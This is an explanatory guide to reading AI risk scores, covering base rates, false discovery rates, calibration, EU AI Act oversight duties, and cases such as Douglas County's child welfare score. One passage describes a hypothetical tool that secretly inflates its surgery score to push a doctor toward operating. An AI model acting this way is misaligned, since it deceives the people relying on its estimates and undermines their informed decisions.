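# How Human Reviewers Can Read AI Scores and Recommendations Correctly

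## What reviewers are given and what reading it correctly requires

AI systems now inform many decisions about people. Hospitals use them to estimate which patients are about to deteriorate, courts to grade the risk that a defendant will reoffend, child protection agencies to rank incoming reports, and benefits offices to pick out claims that may be fraudulent. Often a reviewer must read the system's output before acting on it, confirming it or overruling it.

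Organisations rely on reviewers to catch the system's mistakes, which they can only do if they know what its output means. A screen that shows only "0.83" or "high risk" leaves out most of what they need to use it: what event the result refers to, which other cases it compares this one with, and how often the system gets such cases wrong.

### The outputs and the people

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets rules for AI systems according to their risk, defines an AI system partly as one that produces "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" (as quoted in the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*). Reviewers usually see these outputs as a score, a label, a recommendation, generated text or an explanation, and often see several at once.

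A score is a number the system assigns to a case. It may be a probability, a rank, a similarity or a severity, and reviewers can seldom tell which from the number alone. If a fraud tool gives a claim 83, that could mean that 83 in 100 claims like it are fraudulent. It could also mean that the claim scored higher than 83% of all claims, which can happen even if almost no claims are fraudulent.

Labels such as "high risk" or "flagged" usually come from scores. Somebody chose a cut-off, and every case above it gets the same label, however far above it is. A recommendation names an action, such as "refer to an investigator". Choosing an action takes more than an estimate of risk. Somebody must also have judged, perhaps years ago and without writing it down, how much trouble for honest claimants is acceptable for each fraud detected.

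Generated text is harder to evaluate. A language model might write a two-page assessment of a claim that summarizes the file, makes an argument and cites documents. Any of its dozens of statements may be wrong, and it seldom comes with an error rate for any of them. Explanations are outputs too. A line such as "main factors: recent change of address, shared bank account" comes from a method that can also fail. Even when the method works, the line describes what moved the score, so a reviewer who takes it as a list of evidence against the claimant has misread it.

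Besides the reviewer, two organisations matter: the provider and the deployer. Under the Act's definitions, given in the glossary of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. For example, a software company that sells a fraud-detection tool is a provider, and the benefits office that uses it is a deployer.

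The provider, the deployer and the reviewer each have part of the information needed to read the model's output correctly. The provider knows which recorded event the model learned to predict and how it performed in testing. The deployer knows, or could find out, how common fraud is among its own claimants. The reviewer knows the case, including details the model never received, such as that the claimant changed address because of a fire. Unless the provider and deployer pass on what they know, the reviewer has to guess it.

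A reviewer interprets an output correctly when they conclude neither more nor less than it supports. For a single flag from a single tool, what the flag supports can be calculated exactly with arithmetic.

### What a fraud flag means

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, is 1%. The office screens the claims with a tool that has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that the tool flags, so it flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent claims. Specificity is the share of cases without the outcome that the tool does not flag, so it passes 9,405 of the 9,900 honest claims and flags the other 495.

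| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity are fractions of the columns, so computing them requires knowing which claims were fraudulent. A tester with a set of closed cases knows this, but a reviewer knows only whether the tool flagged a claim and wants to find out whether it is fraudulent. Fractions of the rows are useful for that. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged cases that the tool flagged wrongly, here 495 out of 585, or about 85%. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged cases that it should have flagged, here 10 out of 9,415, or about 0.1%.

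So when a tool that is "95% specific" flags a claim, the probability that the claim is fraudulent is about 15%. Specificity is the probability that an honest claim won't be flagged, not the probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent. Most flagged claims are honest because 5% of the 9,900 honest claims is far more than 90% of the small number of fraudulent ones.

The general formula makes the dependence plain:

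false discovery rate = (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) ÷ [(1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) + sensitivity × base rate]

With the office's figures that is 0.0495 ÷ (0.0495 + 0.009), or 0.846. Using odds is a quicker way to do the same sum in one's head. A flag multiplies the odds of fraud by sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), which for this tool is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. The odds are 1 to 99 before the flag and 18 to 99 after it, or 2 to 11, which is a 2 in 13 chance of fraud.

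The multiplier of 18 belongs to the tool, and the 1 to 99 belongs to the office. Move the tool to a unit that sees only claims a caseworker has already found suspicious, with a base rate of 10%, and the false discovery rate drops to a third. For a flag to justify being 95% sure, slightly more than half of all the claims would have to be fraudulent. This is less far-fetched than it sounds, because developers sometimes test a model on a set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. A provider who did so with this tool could report, quite truthfully, that about 95% of its flags were right. The office that bought it would find that about 15% were. (All this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one place to another. They may not, if fraud takes a different form there.)

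For rare outcomes, improving sensitivity hardly raises the share of flags that are correct. If the tool caught every fraudulent claim, it would still wrongly flag 495 legitimate ones, and that share would rise only from 15% to 17%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% would cut the wrong flags to 99, alongside 90 correct ones.

Overall accuracy, the figure most readers would ask for first, is close to useless here. The tool classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 claims correctly, just under 95%, but a tool that never flagged anything would classify 9,900 correctly, or 99%, and catch no fraud. The false omission rate can also make a tool look better than it is. A rate of 0.1% looks superb, but an unscreened claim has only a 1% chance of being fraudulent, so an unflagged claim is about nine times less likely to be fraudulent than an unscreened one.

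The tool may still be useful. An investigator who opened files at random would find one fraud per hundred files. One who opened only flagged files would find a fraud in every six or seven, and would reach 90 of the 100 frauds after opening fewer than 6% of all files. An office might be very happy with that if a flag only leads to a phone call, but 495 wrong flags would be unacceptable if each one stopped a family's payments.

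The 15% figure is limited because it is an average over all flagged claims, and some are surely more suspect than others. A score might separate them, but a reviewer can read it as a probability only if it is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities closely match observed frequencies.

### Reading, trusting, agreeing and deciding

A flag from this tool means roughly a 15% chance of fraud, which is fifteen times the average here. Reviewers misread the flag if they treat it as near proof, or if they ignore it because they have heard that most flags are wrong.

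A reviewer's trust in the tool, meaning a general willingness to rely on it, is separate from understanding what its output means. One officer may distrust the tool because nobody outside the company has checked its figures, yet know exactly what a flag would mean if those figures were correct. Another may trust the tool but wrongly believe that every flag is 95% certain.

Agreement between reviewers and the tool is easier to measure than either, but it is a poor substitute. At most 90 of the 585 flags in this office are correct, so reviewers who confirmed 98% of them as fraud would wrongly accuse at least 483 people, though a manager may take the high rate as a sign that people and tool are working well together. A low rate of agreement also proves little, since reviewers may be rejecting correct flags or incorrect ones. Reviewers can also agree with a flag for unrelated reasons, such as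 noticing that the payslips in the file are forged.

A reviewer can also read a score correctly and still decide badly. An officer might know that a flag means a 15% chance of fraud yet suspend every flagged claim, leaving 495 honest households without money while the office investigates. The fault lies in how the officer weighed the harm of suspension against the money at stake, or perhaps in a rule that left no choice, so better numbers on the screen would not fix it.

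A reviewer can also misread a flag and still reach the right decision because the procedure is good. An officer who wrongly believes that flags are 95% certain may follow the office's procedure, ask the claimant for bank statements, find everything in order and close the case. If the statements had been ambiguous, the procedure would not have corrected the misreading, because ambiguous evidence leaves people roughly where they started, which for this officer was 95%. Interpretation matters in practice even where good procedures exist, mainly because the reviewer's reading of the flag is the starting point for weighing everything else in the file.

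### The duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires that it be possible to read the output of "high-risk" systems correctly. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit, AI components in robot-assisted surgery, and certain systems that control access to essential public services. A tool that screens benefit claims may well be high-risk too, depending on its exact purpose. One reason the overview gives for having rules is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system produced a given result. This makes it hard to tell whether the system has unfairly disadvantaged someone, such as an applicant for public benefits.

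Two articles carry the duties that concern reading. The first deals with information. Under the European Commission's *Article 13* text, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems to be transparent enough that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must also supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". Among other things the instructions have to contain:

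- the system's intended purpose;
- the level of accuracy found in testing, with its metrics, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it;
- where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output;
- when appropriate, its performance on particular groups of people, and specifications for the input data;
- where applicable, information that enables deployers to interpret the output;
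- the human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation.

The fraud table shows a gap in the Article's list, which does not mention base rates or false discovery rates. The item that might cover them, information for interpreting the output, applies only "where applicable". Sensitivity and specificity would fit under accuracy and its metrics, but so, it seems, would the nearly worthless figure of 95% overall accuracy. Instructions that leave a deployer unable to work out what a flag means are arguably neither complete nor clear. That seems the better reading of the Article, but the text does not say so explicitly. The provider cannot know every customer's base rate, so the most it can do is publish the sensitivity and specificity it has measured, describe the cases it measured them on, and explain how to combine them with a local base rate.

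The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, "correctly interpret" its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. These five requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Point (c) of paragraph 4, which covers interpretation, gives the available interpretation tools and methods as an example of what providers should take into account, but it doesn't define "correctly". Because the duty is only to enable correct interpretation, a provider could meet it in full and reviewers could still misread every flag. By comparison, the test in US guidance on medical software depends on whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

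Automation bias, point (b) of the same paragraph, is the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. The Act rightly separates it from misinterpretation. An officer at the end of a long shift may know that most flags are wrong and still confirm the next one without opening the file. That officer shows automation bias but has not misread the flag. Another officer may confirm it because they believe flags are 95% certain, which is a misinterpretation. The two look identical from outside, but the fraud table would correct only the second officer's mistake. The first officer needs more time or fewer cases.

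For one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as faces, the Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second reviewer guards against carelessness by the first, but offers much less protection if both have learned the same wrong idea of what a match score means.

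A provider also cannot avoid these duties by citing human review. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk, because it changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which it is used.

These requirements are not yet binding because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed the high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in the regulated products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices.

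Official advice on what the duties mean in practice is also late. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the Commission had promised a series of guidelines for the following year. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists one set on applying the high-risk requirements, which include Articles 13 and 14. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, published in May 2026, cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements to later documents. In November, the Commission released a draft questionnaire for deployers who must assess a system's impact on people's rights before using it. Its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes the draft,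 which is open for comment until 15 January 2027.

The guidelines on the requirements themselves appear not to have come out by early December 2026, though the evidence is mostly a lack of any mention of them. The news section of *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, covers the questionnaire but not these guidelines. A Portuguese government list, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, records guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 as open for public consultation until 23 June 2026, but does not show them as published. That entry may confuse them with the classification drafts, which were out for consultation at the time.

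Technical standards could fill the gap, because the Act presumes that a system built to an official harmonised standard complies with the matching requirements. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, with the rest still in development. Providers drafting instructions for use today, and benefits offices training their reviewers, therefore have to work out from the statistics how to read each system's output correctly.

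## What a score measures

A reviewer who sees a fraud score of 83 has to know what kind of number it is before working out what it means for the claim. Six kinds are common, and they can look the same on screen.

| Kind of number | What a reviewer can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an event | How often the event happens in cases like this one | How much harm the event would do |
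| Rank | Which cases scored higher or lower | How likely the event is, even for the top case |
| Similarity | How alike the system found two items, such as two photographs | Whether both come from the same person or source |
| Likelihood ratio | How strongly a finding favours one explanation over another | How probable either explanation is |
| Severity | How bad something is, or would be | How likely it is |
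| Confidence in a label | How strongly the model favours the label it chose | How likely the event is, until one also reads the label |

The likelihood ratio is probably the least familiar. The fraud flag's multiplier of 18 is a likelihood ratio, which means a flag is 18 times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones. Most of the office's flagged claims are still honest, so reading the multiplier as "fraud is 18 times as likely as honesty" is an easy but serious mistake.

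Confidence in a label is more dangerous, because its meaning reverses when the label changes. Suppose one patient's screen shows "low risk, 80% confident" and another's shows "80% risk". If the model has only two labels and its probabilities are accurate, the first patient has a 20% chance of deteriorating and the second an 80% chance. A nurse who reads only the number could send the wrong patient home. Near the cut-off, the number is almost useless by itself. If the label changes at 50%, a patient whose risk rises from 49% to 51% goes from "low risk, 51% confident" to "high risk, 51% confident".

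A reassuring label can indicate above-average risk even when the AI's confidence in it is high. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, "95% confident that this claim is honest" means a 5% chance of fraud, five times the average.

### The ambiguity of "20 percent"

Even a number called a probability can have several meanings. *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, by Cen, Siderius and colleagues, gives the example of a weather app that shows a 20 percent chance of rain in Boston today. The figure might mean that it will rain for about a fifth of the day, that it rains on 20 out of 100 days with the same weather conditions, or that two meteorologists in ten predict rain. It might also mean that rain is certain, with the 20 percent describing either how much of the Boston area will get rain or how heavy the rain will be. Someone dressed for an important event might take an umbrella if the figure describes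 how heavy the rain will be, but leave it at home if only two meteorologists in ten expect rain.

People interpret the same forecast in different ways. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes a survey in which Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities to explain a "30% chance of rain tomorrow". Several people in New York and Berlin thought it meant that three meteorologists in ten expected rain. People in Amsterdam tended to think it referred to the amount of rain, and a woman in Berlin said that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black. Meteorologists normally mean that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten.

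Cen and colleagues describe a hiring tool that gives an applicant a 20 percent likelihood of succeeding in a job. That score could reflect something about the applicant's abilities. It could also reflect that the applicant studied chemistry and the only other chemistry graduate the company ever hired did badly, which is very weak evidence about this applicant. An employer would want to know which, but can't tell from the score, because it is 20 percent either way.

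Developers may not know what their numbers mean either. According to Cen and colleagues, people call the outputs of many deep neural networks probabilities simply because they fall between 0 and 1. Whether that name is accurate depends on how well calibrated the outputs are.

### Giving one person a probability

Suppose the hiring tool is well calibrated, so a fifth of the applicants it rates at 20 percent succeed. It is still unclear what the 20 percent means for any one applicant, who will either succeed or fail.

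Stephen Hart and colleagues argued in 2007 that group figures hardly apply to individuals, because the margin of error around a prediction of violence becomes enormous for a single person. They illustrated this with a card game in which the player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. Over 10,000 deals the player can expect to win between 74% and 76% of the time, but for one deal they put the interval at 12% to 99%. Dawid rejects this calculation because a single deal ends in a win or a loss, so it has no success rate to put an interval around. The probability of a win is still 75%.

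People are not interchangeable in the way that shuffled deals are. Dawid asks how likely a man called Sam is to die in the next 12 months. An insurer could find people who match Sam on age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise, and count how many of them died within a year. But Sam also belongs to other groups, such as people with his job or his family history, and each has its own death rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Adding detail doesn't obviously solve it, because the group of people who match Sam shrinks until only Sam is left.

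There also isn't always one natural way to narrow the group. In another of Dawid's examples, a student called Karl is about to sit a statistics exam. Suppose he has failed 10% of his other exams, and 60% of the other students fail statistics. Both figures are valid and relevant to his chances. Stern (2010) points out in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* that medicine has the same difficulty. Valid prediction methods can give the same patient very different risks because they use different risk factors.

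Dawid's solution, which seems right but incomplete, is to treat a risk as relative to the information used to estimate it. Say a model uses five facts about each of 1,000 people and gives all of them a risk of 40%. A further test then splits them into 500 people with a risk of 10% and 500 with a risk of 70%. The average is still 40%, so the first forecast was correct for anyone who had only the five facts, but someone who has the test result should use it. On this view, there need not be a "true" risk for a better model to find. Dawid goes further in a footnote, stating that objective individual risks do not exist.

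A probability for one person could express the odds at which a forecaster would bet on an outcome. Dawid imagines assessing Cain, a prisoner who is up for parole. He would consider everything known about Cain and others, then name the odds at which he would bet that Cain will commit a violent act. Nobody can compare that number with Cain's real risk, but people can check the forecaster's record over many prisoners and trust or discount the forecast for Cain accordingly.

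This gives reviewers some freedom to depart from a score, within limits. The fraud model's estimate covers all claimants with similar inputs. An officer who knows that a claimant moved because of a fire can place that claimant in a narrower group, and has good reason to think the risk there is lower. But nobody has counted frauds in the narrower group, so the size of the adjustment is a guess. Dawid warns that professionals are often very confident in judgements of this kind that turn out to be far from valid, and thinks courts might reasonably prefer a cruder estimate from a few fixed characteristics because it is easier to get right.

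### What has to accompany a score

If a risk depends on the group and on the information, a bare percentage is incomplete. For a predictive score to have a definite meaning, somebody must state four things:

- the event, in the form in which the training data record it;
- the time window in which it may happen;
- the population from which the estimate comes;
- the treatment or intervention that the prediction assumes.

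Few scores come with all four. Dawid gives a typical output of the Classification of Violence Risk, a program whose results can inform testimony on whether to commit someone to psychiatric care. The output gives a 26% likelihood, with a range of 20% to 32%, that the person will commit a violent act toward another person in "the next several months". The event is reasonably clear, but "several months" could mean three or nine. The output doesn't specify a population or whether the person is in hospital or at liberty during those months, which is what the court has to decide.

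People also drop details when they pass a figure on. When the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 about having a preventive double mastectomy, she said her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. Dawid thinks the number came from the website of a testing company, Myriad Genetics, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Jolie's version left out the "up to", the age limit and the group it applied to.

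The assumed intervention is the easiest of the four items to overlook. A model trained on hospital records learns how patients fared under the care they received. If doctors always treated one group aggressively and most of its members recovered, the model will rate that group as low risk. A doctor who then withholds treatment because of the low score removes the care that made the score low. Cen and colleagues describe a treatment tool whose score is explicitly the probability that a patient's condition will worsen without surgery. That wording makes the assumption clear, though the patient would also want to know the probability with surgery.

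In Cen and colleagues' hypothetical example, the tool has learned that the doctor tends to avoid surgery, so it raises the score from 0.7 to 0.9 to push the doctor toward operating. This might lead to better decisions on average, but the score is no longer an estimate of anything, and neither the doctor nor the patient can tell. Cen and colleagues prefer written specifications that explain what a system's inputs and outputs mean, what data it was trained on and how it produces its results.

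### Removal from home in Douglas County

The child welfare score used in Douglas County, near Denver, is unusually well documented but still easy to misread. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, county staff decide whether to investigate ("screen in") or take no further action ("screen out"). In 2019 the county began giving screening teams a score from 1 to 20 to consider. The tool's developers, Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, summarise the score in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) as indicating the likelihood that a child will be removed from home within two years of the referral.

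The score is a rank. The model first calculates each referral's probability of removal, and the developers then sort the referrals by probability into 20 groups of equal size, so that the 5% with the lowest risk score 1 and the 5% with the highest score 20. Reviewers need a conversion table to turn a score back into a probability. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that a child with a score of 20 had a 35% chance of removal within 24 months, and that children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance. So about two-thirds of the children who score 20 would stay at home over that period, and the risk at a score of 8 is much closer to the risk at a score of 2 than the gap between the scores suggests. The county's screen did show the predicted removal rate beside each score, which many tools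 don't do.

A score's meaning also depends on the population used to set the bands. Vaithianathan and colleagues used data from greater Denver, where families have higher risks than in Douglas County. Low scores are therefore more common in the county than the 5% bands suggest, and a score of 20 is presumably rarer. Eiermann and colleagues write that the training data excluded Douglas County, but the developers list Douglas among the counties in their research data.

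The model scores every child named on a referral, including siblings who are not reported as victims, and the referral takes the highest score, so a 20 may belong to a sibling of the alleged victim. Staff training also stressed that the score does not reflect the current allegation. It summarizes the family's history with child welfare and public benefits, along with the ages and number of people involved, so a score of 3 is not evidence that a reported bruise was an accident.

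The model's full target outcome, the recorded event it learned to predict, is removal or placement within 24 months "if screened in". The summary drops those last three words, even though screening in is what the team is deciding. The score estimates how likely removal is if the county investigates. The team presumably also wants to know how likely the child is to come to harm if the county doesn't investigate, which involves a different event and the opposite assumption. The developers found that among children in past Douglas County referrals who would have scored 20 but whom staff screened out, 27% had a new referral and went into placement within two years. That figure doesn't measure the risk of harm without an investigation, because it again counts placements and because staff had chosen which reports to screen out.

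Removal is also a decision by officials, who can remove a child who was safe or miss one who was not. Vaithianathan and colleagues call it a proxy, a measurable stand-in, for a wider set of bad outcomes, and they tested whether it works as one. Children who had ever scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as others to have a later case involving a death or near-death. For Black children the ratio was only 1.4, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 3.9, so the data are compatible with no relationship or with one as strong as the one for children overall. The developers consider the differences between racial groups statistically insignificant but advise telling screening staff about them.

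### Cost in place of need

A proxy can do much more damage when its users don't treat it as one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to identify patients with complex needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. The system prompted doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th.

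The health systems wanted to know who needed care, but the algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. It predicted costs well for both Black and White patients, so checking the scores against the following year's bills would have revealed few problems. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care that year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

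The same scores corresponded to different levels of illness in Black and White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the gap to spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than White patients. They suggest several causes, including difficulty in getting to care and lower trust in doctors. Because less was spent on equally sick Black patients, an accurate forecast of cost would understate their illness. Leaving race out of the algorithm's inputs did not prevent this.

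Cost was an understandable target because one aim of the programme was to save money, and sicker patients cost more on average. To find out how much the choice mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The illness model's highest-risk group accounted for a modestly smaller share of all costs, 12.1% compared with 16.5% for the cost model's group.

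Doctors had a chance to correct the scores but barely did. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference is well within the range of chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same bands would have given 26.9%. The doctors could see information from each patient's records, but a doctor who took the score as a measure of illness would have had little reason to suspect that one patient was much sicker than another with the same score.

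### Similarity between faces

The four-part list suits predictions, but some scores do not predict anything. A face recognition system reduces each photograph to a set of numbers, called a template, and calculates how close two templates are. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) warns that the resulting similarity score is not a probability, a likelihood or a "percentage match". Each developer picks its own scale. Many scales run from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, but others run from 0 to 19,000, 2 to 3, or 0.6 to 0.9.

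Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a presentation from the US standards agency NIST, illustrates this with photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Four algorithms compared them:

| Algorithm's year | Similarity score | False match rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6803.72 | below 0.0000005 | Strong match |
| 2025 | 0.4118 | below 0.0000005 | Strong match |
| 2014 | 2521 | 0.48 | Failed match |
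| 2014 | 0.562 | 0.002 | Failed match |

These scores can be compared by their false match rates, the share of comparisons between different people that score at least that high. One pair of strangers in 500 would reach 0.562 with the 2014 algorithm, while fewer than one pair in two million would reach 0.4118 with the 2025 algorithm. A reviewer who read the scores as percentages would wrongly trust the 0.562 more.

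The false match rate also varies with the population. For one algorithm at a fixed threshold, Grother shows that the rate among men aged 20 to 35 ranges from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on where the men were born. Photo quality affects scores too. According to the National Academies, a low score may mean that the faces belong to different people, or only that one picture was out of focus. Grother adds that very low-resolution images of two different people can produce a high score.

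The false match rate is the complement of specificity, so reviewers can misread it in the same way as the "95% specific" fraud tool, by taking it for the probability that a particular match is false. With a false match rate of 0.002, a comparison against 12 million strangers would produce about 24,000 false matches. The National Academies note that searches in criminal investigations usually have no minimum score and return the most similar faces whether or not the person is in the database.

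To work out from a similarity score how likely it is that two photographs show the same person, a reviewer needs a likelihood ratio and an estimate of how probable a match was beforehand. Suppose testing has shown that a certain score is a million times as common when two photographs show the same person as when they show different people, which is a likelihood ratio of one million. Police compare a face on film with a photograph of one resident of a city of 12 million, knowing only that the person on film lives there. The score raises the odds that they are the same person from about 1 to 12 million to about 1 to 12, a probability of roughly 8%. At a passport gate where 999 in 1,000 travellers carry their own passport, the same score would make it practically certain that the passport photo shows the traveller.

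## When a score can be read as a probability

A fraud tool that shows 80% seems to need less interpretation than a face recognition score does, because the number already looks like a probability. Whether it is one depends on the tool's record. If 80% of the claims that receive this score turn out to be fraudulent, a reviewer can take the number at face value. A score is calibrated when this holds at every level:

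P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

S is the score, s is one of its possible values, and Y is 1 if a case has the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. In words, among all cases with score s, the fraction with the outcome is s.

The condition applies to a group of cases, whose members can differ a great deal. Dawid's 1,000 people with a risk of 40% would meet it as a group, even though a further test splits them into people with a risk of 10% and people with a risk of 70%. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines calibration relative to a way of grouping cases. In the weakest version, all cases form one group and each gets the base rate. In the ideal version, every distinct combination of inputs is its own group. Ordinary calibration falls in between because it groups cases by their score. Choosing how to group cases is the reference class problem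 again, which calibration does not solve.

### Calibration and discrimination

If the benefits office gave every claim a score of 1%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, because 1% of claims are fraudulent, but they wouldn't help a reviewer decide which file to open. Pavlovic (2025) makes the same point in *Understanding Model Calibration* with ten pictures, seven of which show cats. A model that answers "cat" every time with 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

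Such a model lacks discrimination, the ability to rank cases with the outcome above cases without it. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). In fraud detection, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A model can have good discrimination and very poor calibration. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women its AUROC was 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order, but a woman with a 90% risk would see 0.9% on her report. So a supplier who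 quotes a high AUROC has given no evidence that the percentages are right.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Douglas County's conversion table, for example, turns a rank from 1 to 20 into a removal rate, but a table like this cannot correct a model that ranks cases in the wrong order.

### Reading a reliability table

A reliability table compares scores with actual outcomes. Suppose a hospital uses data from 1,000 past patients to check a tool that predicts readmission within a year.

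| Score | Patients | Readmissions expected | Readmissions observed | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 80 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 400 | 160 | 160 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 200 | 160 | 120 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 360 | 360 | 36% |

Of the 200 patients with a score of 0.8, 120 came back, so the score overstates their risk and a doctor should read it as about 60%. A score of 0.1 understates the risk, which is actually 20%. Only the score of 0.4 matches the readmission rate. The tool would still pass the weakest of the checks that Van Calster and colleagues list, which compares the average score with the overall rate, because it predicted 360 readmissions and 360 occurred.

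The number of patients in each row matters. With 200 patients, the margin of error around 60% is about 7 points either way, so chance can't explain the gap between 60% and the predicted 80%. If the row had held ten patients and six had come back, it would show very little, because even if the 0.8 were exactly right, six or fewer would come back about one time in eight.

A table compiled after the tool went into use can also mislead. Perhaps nurses saw the high scores, arranged home visits and kept 40 patients out of hospital. In that case, 0.8 was a good estimate of the chance of admission without the visits.

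Suppliers often condense such a table into one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between score and observed share, weighted by the number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in row ÷ all cases) × |observed share − average score|

For the hospital's tool this is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.08. No patient's score is off by this average of 8 points. The scores are off by 10 points for 40% of patients, by 20 points for 20%, and not at all for the other 40%.

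The ECE also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, because it uses absolute values. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports overconfidence, which is the average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers. The analogous figure for the hospital's tool would be zero, because the errors at the top and bottom cancel out.

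Real scores take many values, so testers first sort them into bins. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that a bin can conceal opposite errors. If a bin holds 100 patients scored 0.7, of whom 90 come back, and 100 scored 0.9, of whom 70 come back, it looks perfect because the average score and the return rate are both 80%. The ECE also depends on the number of bins. Pavlovic gets an ECE of 0.10 for nine predictions in five bins, but ten bins give about 0.18 for the same predictions. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that the ECE of an equally well calibrated model falls as the test set grows. Two suppliers' figures are therefore hardly comparable unless they used the same cases and the same bins. For a reviewer assessing one patient, the row for that patient's score is more useful than the ECE.

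### Moving a score to a new setting

A reliability table describes the place and period its data came from. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish internal validation, which tests a model on people from the population it was developed on, from external validation, which tests it on people from another place, time or setting. Internal validation can't show whether the model's percentages will be accurate elsewhere, and a change in the base rate is enough to make them wrong.

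Suppose a tool is well calibrated at a hospital where 10% of patients have a certain condition. A clinic where 2% of patients have it then buys the tool. Each sees 10,000 patients.

| | Hospital | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 1,000 | 200 |
| Of these, with a score of 50% | 100 | 20 |
| Patients without the condition | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Of these, with a score of 50% | 100 | 109 |
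| Share of 50% scores with the condition | 50% | about 16% |

The tool scores patients with and without the condition just as it did before. In both places, a tenth of the patients with the condition score 50%, as do about one in 90 of those without it. But a much smaller share of the clinic's patients have the condition, so a patient there who scores 50% has a 16% chance of having it.

There is a formula for the correction:

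new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

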